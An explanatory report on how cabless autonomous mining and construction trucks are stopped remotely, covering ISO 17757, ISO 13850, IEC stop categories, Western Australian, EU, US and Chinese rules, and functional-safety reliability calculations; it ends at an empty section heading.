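# Emergency stops and remote override for cabless mining and construction machines

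## What is a cabless machine, and who can stop it?

A cabless machine is a haul truck, loader or other mobile machine built without an operator's station, so nobody can drive it from on board. Most of those at work today are trucks that carry coal, ore or rock in open-pit mines. Software steers and brakes them, while people in a control room assign their work and monitor them by radio. An emergency stop is a function that a person triggers with a single action to halt a machine and avert or reduce harm. Because a cabless truck has no driver on board to brake, someone outside has to act, and the command usually has to cross a radio link before the brakes respond.

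### One truck, one trip

EACON (2026), a Beijing supplier of driving systems, announced in August that one such truck, the AT150, was working at a mine in northern China. The AT150 carries 136 tonnes, runs on batteries and has no fixed front or rear, so it can drive up to an excavator and leave without turning around. Dispatch software assigns the truck its jobs, taking into account its battery charge, the production plan and which chargers are free. Sensors facing both directions detect road edges, obstacles and other vehicles, and the driving software uses their data to plan a path and a stopping point. If the assigned dumping spot becomes unavailable, the software selects another. According to CCE Online News, most driverless haul trucks use satellite signals and inertial sensors to compute their position to within centimetres.

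Excavator operators, mechanics, surveyors, and the drivers of pickups and water trucks still work in mines that use driverless trucks. How many of them come near those trucks depends on the mine. According to Rollins, the owner of the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona set up an isolated zone for 33 driverless trucks and kept the seven trucks that still had drivers in a separate area. At one Chinese site, 56 driverless trucks share the mine with about 500 manned ones, according to *CiDi Eyes Overseas Expansion for Autonomous Mining* (Francis, 2026).

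*Earth-moving machinery and mining* (ISO 17757, 2017), the main international safety standard, points to two people who could stop the truck on this trip. The control-room operator must have a means of stopping every autonomous machine under his or her control. Someone on the ground could also stop the truck with a portable stop device, but only where a risk assessment has shown a need for one. A pickup driver without such a device can only call the control room and rely on a quick answer.

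The truck's own software can also brake. Leonida reports in *Mining's Autonomous Ambitions* that Caterpillar's system predicts where a light vehicle's path will cross a haul truck's and stops the truck in time. This matters because a control-room operator may be responsible for many trucks. Francis reports that one operator at CiDi, a Chinese supplier of driverless trucks, can monitor around 100. No operator can watch that many roads as closely as a driver watches one, so a stop from the control room will presumably tend to follow an alarm or a radio call.

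### Modes, zones and the control room

ISO defines manual mode as one in which an operator controls the machine and is responsible for monitoring its surroundings. A machine with antilock brakes or automatic grade control is still in manual mode, because the operator keeps overall control. Remote control means the operator works the machine from a device located away from it. Teleoperation is remote control that relies on cameras and radio, so the operator needs no direct view. Leonida reports that Komatsu and Liebherr both sell teleoperation for dozers, which lets the operator stay out of the pit.

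In autonomous mode, the machine performs all its safety-critical and earth-moving functions for a defined operation without operator interaction, although a person may still set the destination. A semi-autonomous machine works this way for part of its cycle and needs an operator's active control for the rest. For example, an underground loader might drive itself along the tunnel but need an operator to fill the bucket by remote control.

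These modes don't determine whether a machine has a cab. A truck with a complete cab can run autonomously all year, and an operator can teleoperate a truck without one.

Machines may run in autonomous mode only inside a designated autonomous operating zone. A physical barrier or an electronic system controls which people and vehicles enter and leave the zone. Operators in a control room, which may be far from the site, use the supervisor system to direct and monitor the machines. Fortescue, an Australian iron ore company, told Leonida that it monitors more than 200 trucks from 2,000 km away. People at the roadside can tell which mode a machine is in only by its lamp. ISO recommends flashing green for manual mode and flashing blue for autonomous mode.

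### A driver, an empty cab, no cab

Trade reports use "driverless" and "unmanned" both for trucks with an empty cab and for trucks with no cab. The difference affects which controls a person can reach.

| Control | Driver on board | Empty cab | No cab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal and steering wheel | Always within reach | Usable once the truck has stopped and someone has climbed in | None |
| Key | Within reach | Usable once someone has climbed in | None at a driver's seat; any isolating switch is elsewhere on the machine |
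| Ground-level switch, where fitted | Usable by a person beside a stationary truck | Same | Same |
| Radio | Carries a spoken request to the driver | Carries a stop command to the control system | Carries the stop command, and any remote driving afterwards |

An empty cab is of almost no use in stopping a moving haul truck, because nobody can safely board at speed to reach the brake pedal. A cab is useful during trials, when a safety driver can ride in it and brake, and after a stop, when a mechanic can climb in, switch the truck to manual mode and drive it off the road. A cabless truck that halts on a ramp stays there until somebody restarts it from a distance, drives it by remote control or tows it.

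ISO waives its requirements for an on-board operator where the machine has no operator's station. It still requires that people can stop every autonomous machine from a safe distance, and that each machine has the on-board means to stop itself. It also provides for an "approach mode", in which the machine will not move without on-board intervention, so that people can walk up to it. That intervention can take place at the driver's seat on a truck with a cab, but a cabless truck has to have a control for it somewhere on the body or frame.

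### What counts as a stop

A machine is in a halted state when all motion has ceased and an operator must act before it can move again. A truck that a controller has stopped at a junction is halted if it cannot leave until the controller releases it. A truck queueing at the excavator is only stationary, because it will pull forward as soon as the software finds a gap. "Safe state" is a broader term for any condition, moving or not, in which the assessed risk is acceptable. For example, a truck crawling down a ramp with its brakes and radio link in good order may be in a safe state.

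ISO names two systems that put machines into the halted state. An all-stop system halts every autonomous machine in the operating zone. For example, a controller might use it to shut down a pit where a person on foot has gone missing. A remote stop system halts every autonomous machine within a set range of a mobile stop device, such as a unit with a button that a surveyor carries. Both systems can make an emergency stop, and so can a red button on the machine's frame, which a mechanic might press when the truck starts to roll.

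A latched stop lasts until a person deliberately resets it, like a push-button that stays down until somebody twists it. A self-clearing stop ends when its cause disappears. For example, a truck brakes when a pickup's position signal drops out and drives on when the signal returns. The two kinds of stop can look the same from the ground, and a person who mistakes a self-clearing stop for a latched one may walk in front of a truck that is about to move.

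An interlock prevents motion or access unless a stated condition is met. For example, the control system may block autonomous mode until the braking system has reached its working pressure.

"Remote override" can mean two things. It can mean that a distant operator takes control from the autonomous system, for instance to steer a truck by camera around a fallen rock. It can also mean that the operator suspends one of the system's safety functions but leaves the software in control, for instance by dismissing an obstacle alarm as dust so that the truck will drive on.

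### From concept truck to working fleets

Komatsu unveiled a haul truck without a cab in Las Vegas in 2016, and Mining Magazine's *cabless structure* index lists a report on it dated 4 October. Komatsu already had autonomous versions of its 930E and 830E trucks, but according to Avery in *Komatsu launches no-cab hauler*, it developed the new one exclusively for unmanned use. Scania followed in September 2019 with the AXL, also a concept truck.

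The working fleets came from China. Yuexin Intelligent put a cabless two-way electric truck to work at a molybdenum mine in Luanchuan in June 2021, according to the industry site CNMRA. The site reports that removing the cab increases carrying capacity by up to 20% and that two-way driving cuts transport costs by about 15%. Rock-AI released its cabless Alpha90 in October 2023 and later reached 500 days of round-the-clock operation at a coal mine in Hami. CNMRA calls the Alpha90 the first cabless machine to enter field use in a Chinese open pit, which seems to conflict with its own account of Yuexin's truck at Luanchuan two years earlier.

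In May 2025 the manufacturer XCMG delivered 100 cabless ZNK95 trucks to the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. CNMRA describes this as the world's first delivery of cabless trucks on that scale. The trucks carry 90 tonnes, reach 50 km/h and work at temperatures down to –40°C, according to Huawei, a partner in the project. *Mining Without Drivers* reports that they were still running more than a year later. At the launch, the mine planned to have 300 within three years, according to PM Global's *Huaneng Group and Huawei Launch World's Largest Autonomous Electric Mining Truck Fleet*.

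Manufacturers introduced more cabless trucks in 2026. Boonray showed an electric model in April (International Mining, 2026), and EACON announced the AT150 in August. Sany brought a 100-tonne model to the bauma China trade fair in November (The Construction Index, *Sany unveils cabless mining truck*, 2026).

### How many machines have no cab?

No public count of cabless machines seems to exist, and the totals that suppliers announce cover driverless trucks of every kind. CiDi, for example, had shipped more than 1,900 autonomous trucks by August 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). Rollins reports that these trucks work at nearly 40 mines, with more than 220 at the largest site.

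The published evidence does not show exactly how many of the 1,900 trucks lack a cab, but the number is probably above zero and certainly well short of 1,900. CiDi had delivered 123 trucks by the end of September 2024, and its own cabless truck was still a prototype that November, according to International Mining's *Mining truck automation tech company CiDi files for IPO in Hong Kong* (2024). Those first 123 were therefore almost certainly other designs; one fleet consisted of Sany SKT90E trucks. Nearly 1,800 of the trucks came after September 2024, and any of these could in principle be cabless. By about May 2025, CNMRA was listing CiDi among the companies that had released cabless models. CiDi's draft prospectus of May 2025 counts 143 complete trucks separately from 60 driving systems sold on their own, and it is unclear whether the 1,900 total also keeps them separate.

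EACON's fleet is larger, at around 3,500 trucks in September 2026, according to Edstrom (2026), in *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*. It includes both the cabless AT150 and six ordinary Komatsu trucks that a gold mine in Australia converted, and again there is no separate count of cabless trucks.

The two established manufacturers, Komatsu and Caterpillar, both automate trucks that have cabs. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large autonomous truck in April 2026, and more than 500 of the 1,000 are 930Es, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. The 930E is a conventional truck with a cab. Caterpillar has sold close to 700 autonomous haulage systems, according to The Bamboo Works' *With BYD backing, autonomous EV mining truck maker Boonray drives toward IPO*, and its conversion kits fit standard models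 that also have cabs.

The typical driverless haul truck of 2026 very probably has an empty cab. The four suppliers' totals add up to about 7,100 trucks, though they aren't counted the same way; one company counts trucks shipped, for example, and another counts trucks installed. The largest fleet that certainly has no cabs is the 100 trucks at Yimin. CNMRA also reports 22 driverless vehicles at Hami and 120 at Luanchuan, two mines that use some cabless trucks. Even if all of those vehicles lacked cabs, which is unlikely, the three mines would have 242 cabless trucks. The real total is higher than the documented one, because CNMRA puts cabless trucks at more than ten mines.

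Construction is further behind. The nearest large-scale use is in quarries, where Caterpillar began with four trucks at a site in Virginia, according to Leonida. In May 2026 it agreed to automate a fleet at a limestone quarry in Michigan (Caterpillar, 2026). Both projects use the Cat 777, which has a cab. Volvo's autonomous fleets had moved 3 million tonnes of material by September 2026, according to *Full Self Hauling* (Borrás, 2026), but we cannot tell from that figure how many machines did the work or how many had cabs. In construction proper, CNMRA mentions a cabless 150-tonne truck that has worked on large water conservancy and civil engineering projects in China. Its operators run it from a console a few hundred metres away.

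## What do standards and laws require of a stop?

International standards have the most detailed rules for stopping driverless machines, but they are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract makes them compulsory. Most mine-safety law was written for machines with drivers, and little of it covers stopping one remotely. A mine's legal duties therefore depend heavily on where it is.

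### The stop clause of ISO 17757

Clause 4.2 of ISO 17757 sets out the stops that an autonomous machine needs. ISO published the current edition in 2019, then reviewed and confirmed it in 2024. Like other ISO standards, the standard separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and a supplier who ignores a recommendation can still claim to conform.

ISO (2019) requires that people be able to put any autonomous or semi-autonomous machine into the halted state from a safe distance, but it does not specify the distance or the method. If the machines have a remote supervisor system, that system must also include an all-stop that lets the operator halt every machine he or she supervises.

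The risk assessment determines whether a site needs a remote stop and over what range the portable device must work, although the device may instead halt the whole operating zone. Two mines with identical trucks can therefore have different requirements. The Bagdad mine, which keeps its driverless trucks in an isolated zone, might reasonably conclude that nobody there needs a portable device. That conclusion would be much harder to justify at the Chinese site where 56 driverless trucks work among about 500 manned ones.

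After an all-stop or a remote stop, a machine must not move again until an operator intervenes. This rule covers only stops that a person has ordered. If a truck brakes by itself, for example because it has lost its radio signal, clause 4.2 does not prevent it from driving on when the signal returns. ISO covers communication failures in a separate clause.

Clause 4.2 is weakest on timing. It recommends that suppliers state the expected and maximum delay before the braking system activates, but it sets no upper limit. The braking tests don't cover this delay either. Testers measure from the moment the driver presses the pedal on a truck with a driver, but on an autonomous truck they start when the braking system receives the on-board command. The test therefore excludes the time the command takes to travel from the control room. At 50 km/h, a two-second delay would add about 28 metres to the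 tested braking distance. A mine needs to know the delay to calculate the total stopping distance, but the supplier may not have published it.

The tests also depend on the truck's software. If the autonomous system keeps the truck below the normal test speed, testers may use the highest speed that the system allows. In ISO's example, the system limits a truck to 40 km/h on slopes of 8 to 10%, so testers may brake it from that speed. The result is a fair guide to the truck's braking only as long as the system enforces the limit.

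ISO waives the on-board operator requirements only for machines without an operator's station, so a truck with an empty cab must still have a working brake pedal. For a cabless truck, the supplier must instead provide the brake instructions and labels wherever the operator is. The waiver is sensible because a brake pedal is useless without a driver on board, but it makes cabless trucks more reliant on the stops in clause 4.2.

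The 2019 edition differs from the first in three ways that affect stops, including how it defines an all-stop. The 2017 edition defined it as a system that halts every autonomous machine in the operating zone, although its clause 4.2 required the system to reach only the machines under the operator's control. The 2019 definition covers the machines that the operator supervises. If two controllers divide a zone, one controller's all-stop may leave the other's trucks running, so a mechanic who hears "all-stop" on the radio shouldn't assume that every autonomous machine in the zone has stopped.

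The general requirement has also become stricter. In 2017 a machine needed "a means to be stopped". Since 2019 it has needed a means of reaching the halted state, which it can't leave until an operator acts. The new edition also added requirements for electromagnetic compatibility, which matter for radio stops because interference can corrupt a signal or disturb the electronics that act on it.

### The general rules on emergency stops

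ISO 17757 is a "type-C" standard, meaning that it covers one kind of machine. For machines built to it, it takes precedence over more general standards where they differ. The general standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850. According to its abstract, it applies to all machines, whatever their energy source, except hand-held or hand-operated machines and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk (ISO, 2015).

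Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop overrides every other function in every operating mode. Once somebody presses the button on a truck's frame, neither the dispatch software nor a remote driver can make the truck move. But the stop must not disable functions that protect people, such as fire suppression.

The stop must also latch, so that no start command takes effect until somebody resets the device by hand. The reset must not itself start the machine. After a mechanic twists the button back out, the truck should stay where it is until somebody gives a separate start command.

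Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop can supplement other safeguards but cannot replace them. A mine can't justify letting surveyors walk among moving trucks by giving each surveyor a stop button. The button helps only if the surveyor notices the truck in time and has a free hand.

It is less clear whether the all-stop in a control room has to meet these rules. Clause 4.2 requires a halted state but doesn't use the term "emergency stop", and ISO 17757 does not list ISO 13850 among the standards essential to its application. ISO 13850 calls for a physical device, such as a red palm-sized button, a pull cord or a pedal, so an all-stop that the controller triggers by clicking on a screen could satisfy clause 4.2 and still fail ISO 13850. A cautious buyer would therefore specify both standards in the contract.

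ISO 13850 leaves the electrical details to IEC 60204-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power driving the machine's moving parts.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Example on a haul truck | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts it immediately | A mechanic presses the frame button. The drive loses power, and springs clamp the parking brake as its oil pressure drops | Yes |
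| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The controller slows the truck with its normal brakes while still steering, then cuts the drive power at a standstill | Yes |
| 2 | It stays on throughout and afterwards | The truck brakes for a junction and waits there with its drive live | No |

A working truck ordinarily makes a category 2 stop, which is unsuitable for emergencies because a single faulty command could set the truck moving again. Category 0 is the obvious choice for a stationary truck. A moving truck may need category 1 because it still has to steer while it slows down.

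Neither standard sets a maximum stopping distance for a truck. ISO 13850 does not cover braking, even though braking can be part of an emergency stop. Other standards specify how reliable the stop circuit must be, using performance levels and safety integrity levels.

### Stopping and driving by radio

IEC 62745 covers wireless control systems that link an operator's control station to a machine. A wireless controller must affect only the machines it is meant for, which matters in a pit with dozens of identical trucks. If the machine receives no valid signal for a set time, it must stop automatically. When the signal returns, the machine must stay stopped until somebody deliberately restarts it.

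This last rule fills the gap that clause 4.2 leaves for self-clearing stops, at least where IEC 62745 applies. It clearly suits a surveyor's portable stop device or a control box for a single dozer. It is less suited to a network through which a few controllers supervise a whole fleet, because the trucks drive themselves and can often keep working safely during a brief loss of contact. A mine that follows only ISO 17757 could let its trucks resume by themselves after a short outage, but it would then have to be sure that nobody had walked up to one in the meantime.

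Among the general standards, IEC 60204-1 does not allow a button on a wireless control station to be the only way to trigger an emergency stop. ISO 13850 calls for at least one device that is permanently available on the machine, for example in a fixed position. For a cabless truck, this means a button on the frame or bumper that still works if the radio fails, though it helps only people who are already beside the truck.

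Designers must also prevent confusion between active and inactive buttons. A portable unit with a flat battery still has a red button, and someone in a hurry may press it and expect the truck to stop. ISO 13850 lists several remedies, including buttons that light up only when active and proper storage for unused units.

Remote control has its own standard, ISO 15817, which covers operators who watch the machine directly and those who rely on cameras. Broadly, it calls for a stop control at the remote operator's station and for the machine to stop if the control link fails. ISO 17757 covers remote control only where it forms part of an autonomous machine system. A controller who takes over a cabless truck to steer it around a fallen rock may therefore be working under ISO 15817 until the software resumes driving, and then under ISO 17757 again.

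### Western Australia: guidance with legal weight

Western Australia issued its code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015, before ISO 17757 existed. PACE Today's *WA launches world first autonomous safety codes* reported that the work began because the state's 1994 mine safety act did not specifically cover autonomous systems. Mine operators, manufacturers and officials drafted the code together. In September 2014 they held a joint workshop with the ISO committee preparing ISO 17757, so the two documents share much of their approach.

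The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), is not a law. According to the code, however, a court may use it as evidence of what people know about a hazard and of what a mine could reasonably have done. An inspector may also cite it when ordering a mine to improve or to stop work. A mine may use another method, such as an ISO standard, if it gives equal or better protection. The code uses "must" for existing legal duties and "should" for recommendations.

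The code's provisions on stopping are general, and most are recommendations. A mine should have emergency procedures for isolating all or part of the autonomous area and for shutting down the machines. If part of the system fails, the system should shut down to a safe condition. The controls should also make the operation at least as safe as a conventional mine, even when the trucks lose contact with the main control system. The code doesn't specify a stop device, a delay or a stopping distance.

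The firmer duties apply before the trucks start work and after something goes wrong. A company must submit a project management plan to the regulator for a new autonomous mine. The department's outline for the plan includes the system's layers of protection, how it fails to safety and how the mine would respond to an emergency. Once the trucks are working, the mine must report any moving machine that fails to stop when the control room or its own on-board system commands it to, but need not report one that fails to start on command. These reports give the regulator a record of failed stops, which may be more useful than further general recommendations.

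The code doesn't apply to remote operations centres or to machines under ordinary remote control. This is a surprising omission, because an all-stop usually begins in a control room, and Fortescue monitors its trucks from 2,000 km away. The mine's general safety duties still apply, but the code contains little guidance on control rooms.

The state has since replaced the 1994 act with new work health and safety legislation. Martin Ralph, the state's chief inspector of mines, said in *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* (Australia's Mining Monthly) that officials were reviewing the code to match the new legislation and changes in technology. WorkSafe WA's page *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, updated in February 2025, still offered the 2015 text, which refers to the old act.

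There was no sign of a replacement by mid-2026. The Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee's *Communique 17 June 2026* (2026) records that members endorsed a new code on roads and traffic and heard an update on other draft codes, but it names no revised code for autonomous machines. Members also complained of lengthy processes and extensive approval requirements. The traffic code still needs the minister's approval. Members widened its scope from "haul roads" to "roads" so that it would cover every road on the state's mines, presumably including those that autonomous trucks use.

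### The European Union: a new machinery law

In the European Union, manufacturers must meet the rules on stops before they can sell a machine. The 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force until 20 January 2027, when Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces it. The Directive requires a remote-controlled mobile machine to stop automatically if the driver loses control, the machine receives a stop signal, a safety-related part develops a fault, or no validation signal arrives within a set time. It has no separate rules for machines that drive themselves.

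The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a "supervisory function" that lets a person monitor the machine remotely. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alerts about dangerous situations. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

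The Regulation also allows these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and when the protective devices are working. Read literally, this would block a stop whenever a camera failed, which can hardly be intended. The rule makes sense for starting, because a controller would have to look at the ground around a truck before restarting it after a radio outage. At CiDi, where one operator can monitor around 100 trucks, restarting a whole fleet this way would take some time.

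The Regulation is stricter than ISO 17757 here because it sets fixed limits on what a supervisor can do, while ISO 17757 mostly relies on the risk assessment. It applies to machines placed on the EU market from January 2027, so it won't affect trucks already in use in Europe or trucks sold only in China or Australia.

The EU's AI Act has a more direct stop rule. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk AI systems to let human overseers interrupt a system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that AI used as a safety component in machinery could originally have come under both this act and the Machinery Regulation.

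An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the overlap in July 2026. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation. It adds that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. In May, Taylor Wessing (2026) had described the change as a more nuanced, sector-specific approach.

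Article 14 therefore won't apply directly to the AI in a haul truck. Instead, the European Commission must add the relevant requirements to machinery law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The original date for high-risk systems in general was 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. How the Commission will word the stop-button rule is uncertain, and the rule may not cover every truck that uses AI. The AI Act treats AI in machinery as high-risk only where it serves a safety purpose and the machinery rules require an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation reserves that assessment mainly for safety functions that rely on machine learning, so a truck that brakes according to fixed rules probably wouldn't be covered.

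### The United States and China

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) regulates mines in the United States. Its rules appear to contain no standard specifically for driverless haul trucks, so the general rules for mobile equipment apply. At surface metal and nonmetal mines, a truck's service brakes must be able to stop and hold it with its typical load on the steepest slope it travels. The operator of a self-propelled machine must keep control of it while it is moving. Neither rule fits a cabless truck very well, because it is debatable whether its "operator" is the person in the control room, who may be watching dozens of trucks at once.

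MSHA prescribes emergency stops for some other machines. An unguarded conveyor beside a walkway needs either railings or a stop device that a person who falls against the belt can reach. Under a comparable rule for haul trucks, MSHA would specify who must be able to stop them and from where. In December 2023, MSHA instead added a requirement for mines to have a written safety program for surface mobile equipment. Each mine must identify hazards and decide how to control them, much as it would under the Australian approach.

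China matters most for cabless machines because most of the known fleets work there, but its rules on stops are harder to determine. Open-pit coal mines come under the national Coal Mine Safety Regulations, whose revised version took effect on 1 February 2026, and metal and nonmetal mines come under a separate mandatory standard, GB 16423. Both set binding rules for trucks and mine roads in general, but it is uncertain how far either specifies a remote stop for a truck with nobody on board.

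In April 2024, China's National Mine Safety Administration and other departments set targets for 2026 that included replacing at least 30% of dangerous or arduous jobs in coal mines with intelligent equipment or robots. These targets encourage mines to remove operators from cabs, but they don't specify who can stop a driverless truck.

### Should the rules be fixed, or should each mine assess its own risks?

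Regulators in Australia favour rules based on risk assessment. Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector in Western Australia, argues that this approach lets autonomous systems continue to develop on the surface and underground. Jacques le Roux, Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, told Australia's Mining Monthly that state law makes mine operators responsible for developing systems that suit their circumstances, and that the regulator then audits those systems.

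The main argument for this view is that mines differ. A portable stop device for every person in the pit could save lives where driverless trucks mix with hundreds of manned vehicles, but it would add little in a fenced zone that nobody enters while the trucks are running. Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. ISO's draft on autonomous earth-moving machines, *Earth moving machinery*, is still at the committee stage, and a legislature is unlikely to move faster. But risk-based guidance goes out of date too, as Western Australia's 2015 code shows.

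An autonomous truck at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland reversed into a manned excavator after communications returned. In response, Jason Hill, an industry safety and health representative of Australia's Mining and Energy Union, called for an update to the state's coal mine safety law and for clear guidelines on starting machinery remotely. He also argued that no vehicle should operate while a mineworker is on the ground in the area.

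Workers can check whether a fixed rule is being followed. A mechanic can see whether a truck has started without a deliberate restart, but can't easily judge whether a risk assessment in the site office was sound. Risk-based rules also create a conflict of interest, because the company that assesses the need for a safeguard would usually have to pay for it. Audits can reduce this problem, but only if inspectors have the time and knowledge to challenge the company's reasoning.

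The Goonyella incident supports Hill's view on restarting. Le Roux said that it involved no equipment defects, which suggests that the weakness was in the mine's procedures, and the inspectorate advised mines to review how they start up after communications outages. One incident without injuries is limited evidence, but a rule against unattended restarts would cost little and make sense at any mine. Hill's proposal to stop every vehicle when someone is on the ground is harder to assess, because it depends on the size of "the area". Most mines could probably comply if that means the loading bay where the person is standing, but if it means the whole operating zone, a single surveyor could halt the fleet for an hour.

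Fixed rules therefore seem best suited to matters that vary little from mine to mine, such as a ban on restarting without a deliberate human action or a duty to publish the maximum delay before braking. Who should carry a portable stop device depends on the site, so ISO's reliance on risk assessment is easier to defend in that case.

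## How reliable must a stop be, and how is that shown?

A stop can follow every rule on latching and restarting and still fail because a valve sticks or a receiver fails. Preventing this is a matter of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system performing its protective functions correctly. ISO 17757 requires safety-related controls to reach the "appropriate" performance level and names ISO 13849, ISO 19014, IEC 62061 and IEC 61508 as examples of relevant standards, but it sets no level for the stop itself. China's standard for autonomous machines, GB/T 41862, has much the same wording, according to Code of China (2022). The supplier of a driverless truck must therefore work out how reliable the stop needs to be, and then show that the truck achieves that reliability.

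### From a hazard to a required level

The ISO 19014 series covers functional safety in earth-moving machinery. Part 1, published in a new edition on 9 October 2026, describes how to find the required level. The design team takes one failure of one function, such as brakes that don't respond, and scores its severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm. A chart converts the scores into a level from a (least demanding) to e (most demanding). For the smallest risks, ordinary quality management is enough.

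Severity is the worst harm that could realistically happen. ISO's 2025 draft of part 1 grades it from S0 (an injury that needs only first aid) to S3 (a death). A runaway haul truck could kill someone, so its severity is S3.

Exposure is the percentage of time in which the failure could hurt somebody:

E = A × H × P

A is the share of time the machine spends on the task, H is the share of the task during which the failure would be dangerous, and P is the share of that time when somebody is exposed to the danger. A result below 1% scores E0, a result from 1% up to 10% scores E1, and anything higher scores E2.

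The chance of avoiding harm, which ISO calls controllability, is rated from C0 (high) to C3 (none). It depends on whether the operator notices the problem, has another control to use and can react in time. The rating is better if the operator's foot is already on the other control than if the operator has to reach for it.

Part 5 of the series applies this method to common machines. For a large dump truck whose service brakes fail, ISO assumes that the truck spends up to 90% of its time travelling. The failure is dangerous for 28% of that time, made up of 18% when the truck is going downhill on a curve and 10% when it is trying to stop. The driver is always in the cab, so P is 100%. This gives an exposure of about 25%, or E2. The driver can still reach for the parking brake, which gives C2. With a severity of S3, the required level is d.

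Designers must not count a system's own safeguards when they set its reliability target. For example, a second brake circuit helps a truck reach level d, but it doesn't lower the requirement to level c.

### Taking the driver out of the calculation

In this calculation, the driver is both the person most likely to die and the person who might still stop the truck, so removing the driver reduces the exposure but makes the failure harder to control. Similarly, NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant Guideline* states that autonomous equipment in general reduces the risks to some workers but exposes others to additional and different ones.

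The table repeats the brake calculation for a cabless truck. It uses 10%, ISO's highest foreseeable figure for other machines on a mine haul road.

| | Driver on board | Nobody on board |
|---|---|---|
| Person at risk | The driver | People in other machines |
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | 90% × 28% × 100% = 25% (E2) | 90% × 28% × 10% = 2.5% (E1) |
| Controllability | C2: the driver can apply the parking brake | C3: nobody can react in time |
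| Required level | d | d |

The level in the last column, d, comes from a different row of ISO's table that has the same three scores. In that row, a steering fault sends a truck into a light vehicle or a pedestrian.

The two trucks are at the same level partly by coincidence. If the cabless truck's software could detect the brake failure and apply the parking brake in time, its designers could argue for C2, which would reduce the level to c. If heavy traffic put somebody in the truck's way for 40% of the dangerous time, the exposure would reach E2 and the level would presumably rise to e. ISO's exposure figures are that high only for places such as busy construction sites and parking areas, but a mine that mixes driverless trucks with hundreds of manned vehicles should still make its own estimate.

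A supplier can't simply copy level d from the table, because the table assumes a driver. ISO explains in the June 2026 final draft of part 5 that the levels assume a common layout of controls around an operator's station, and no single fault that disables both the function and its backup. If either assumption is wrong, the designer must do a new analysis. Even moving the brake control from a pedal to a lever changes the score, so a truck with neither a pedal nor a lever needs a new analysis too.

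A remote stop can't count as a backup for failed brakes, because it works through the same brakes. It could count as a backup for faulty driving software, but only if the two don't share a controller or any other part whose failure could disable both.

The required level for the stop command is less obvious. ISO lists emergency stops, remote controls and interlocks among the systems that may need a level. In its final draft of part 2, ISO adds that if one safety function changes how another responds, and both can fail in the same way, the higher of their two levels applies. A stop command works by applying the brakes, so level d seems a reasonable target for the whole chain from button to brake.

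### Four standards and two scales

ISO 13849 covers the safety-related controls of machinery, including hydraulic and mechanical ones, and grades them by performance level (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry and uses safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 to 4. IEC 62061 applies the SIL scale to machinery, up to SIL 3. ISO 19014 uses "machine performance levels" with the same letters as ISO 13849, and ISO treats the two sets of letters as equivalent.

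Both scales correspond to a rate of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the stop unable to work when somebody needs it. A fault that brakes the truck for no reason isn't a dangerous failure in this sense. ISO assesses that fault separately and requires level c for a dump truck, because sudden braking can cause a skid.

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures | SIL |
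|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours | 3 |

Suppliers show that a stop meets level d by calculating its failure rate from data on the individual components. They could not prove it by driving one truck, which would take 167 years to complete a million hours at 6,000 hours a year.

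### Adding up a stop chain

Suppose that a surveyor carries a stop handset. Its signal goes to a receiver on the truck, then to a controller and finally to a valve that applies the brakes. The stop works only if all four parts work, so their failure rates add up. With invented but plausible figures, the sum is:

| Part | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Handset | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Receiver | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
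| Controller | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Brake valve | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Whole chain | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is inside the PL d band. The brake valve contributes more than 40% of it, so even a perfect radio link would only reduce the total to 4 × 10⁻⁷, still PL d. But if the command also had to pass through network equipment with a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c. This matters for an all-stop in a distant control room, which may depend on many more devices than a surveyor's handset does.

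Even a low failure rate per truck adds up across a fleet. Fifty trucks each working 6,000 hours a year run for a total of 300,000 hours. If each has its own chain, the mine should expect about 0.21 dangerous failures a year, or roughly one every five years. Most would hurt nobody, because harm also requires an emergency to occur before anyone finds the fault.

If all 50 trucks shared one handset, the expected number of failures would fall to about 0.15 a year, but a single failure would leave the surveyor unable to stop any of the trucks. The expected number of failures is therefore a poor measure of risk when trucks share equipment.

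### Why a low failure rate isn't enough

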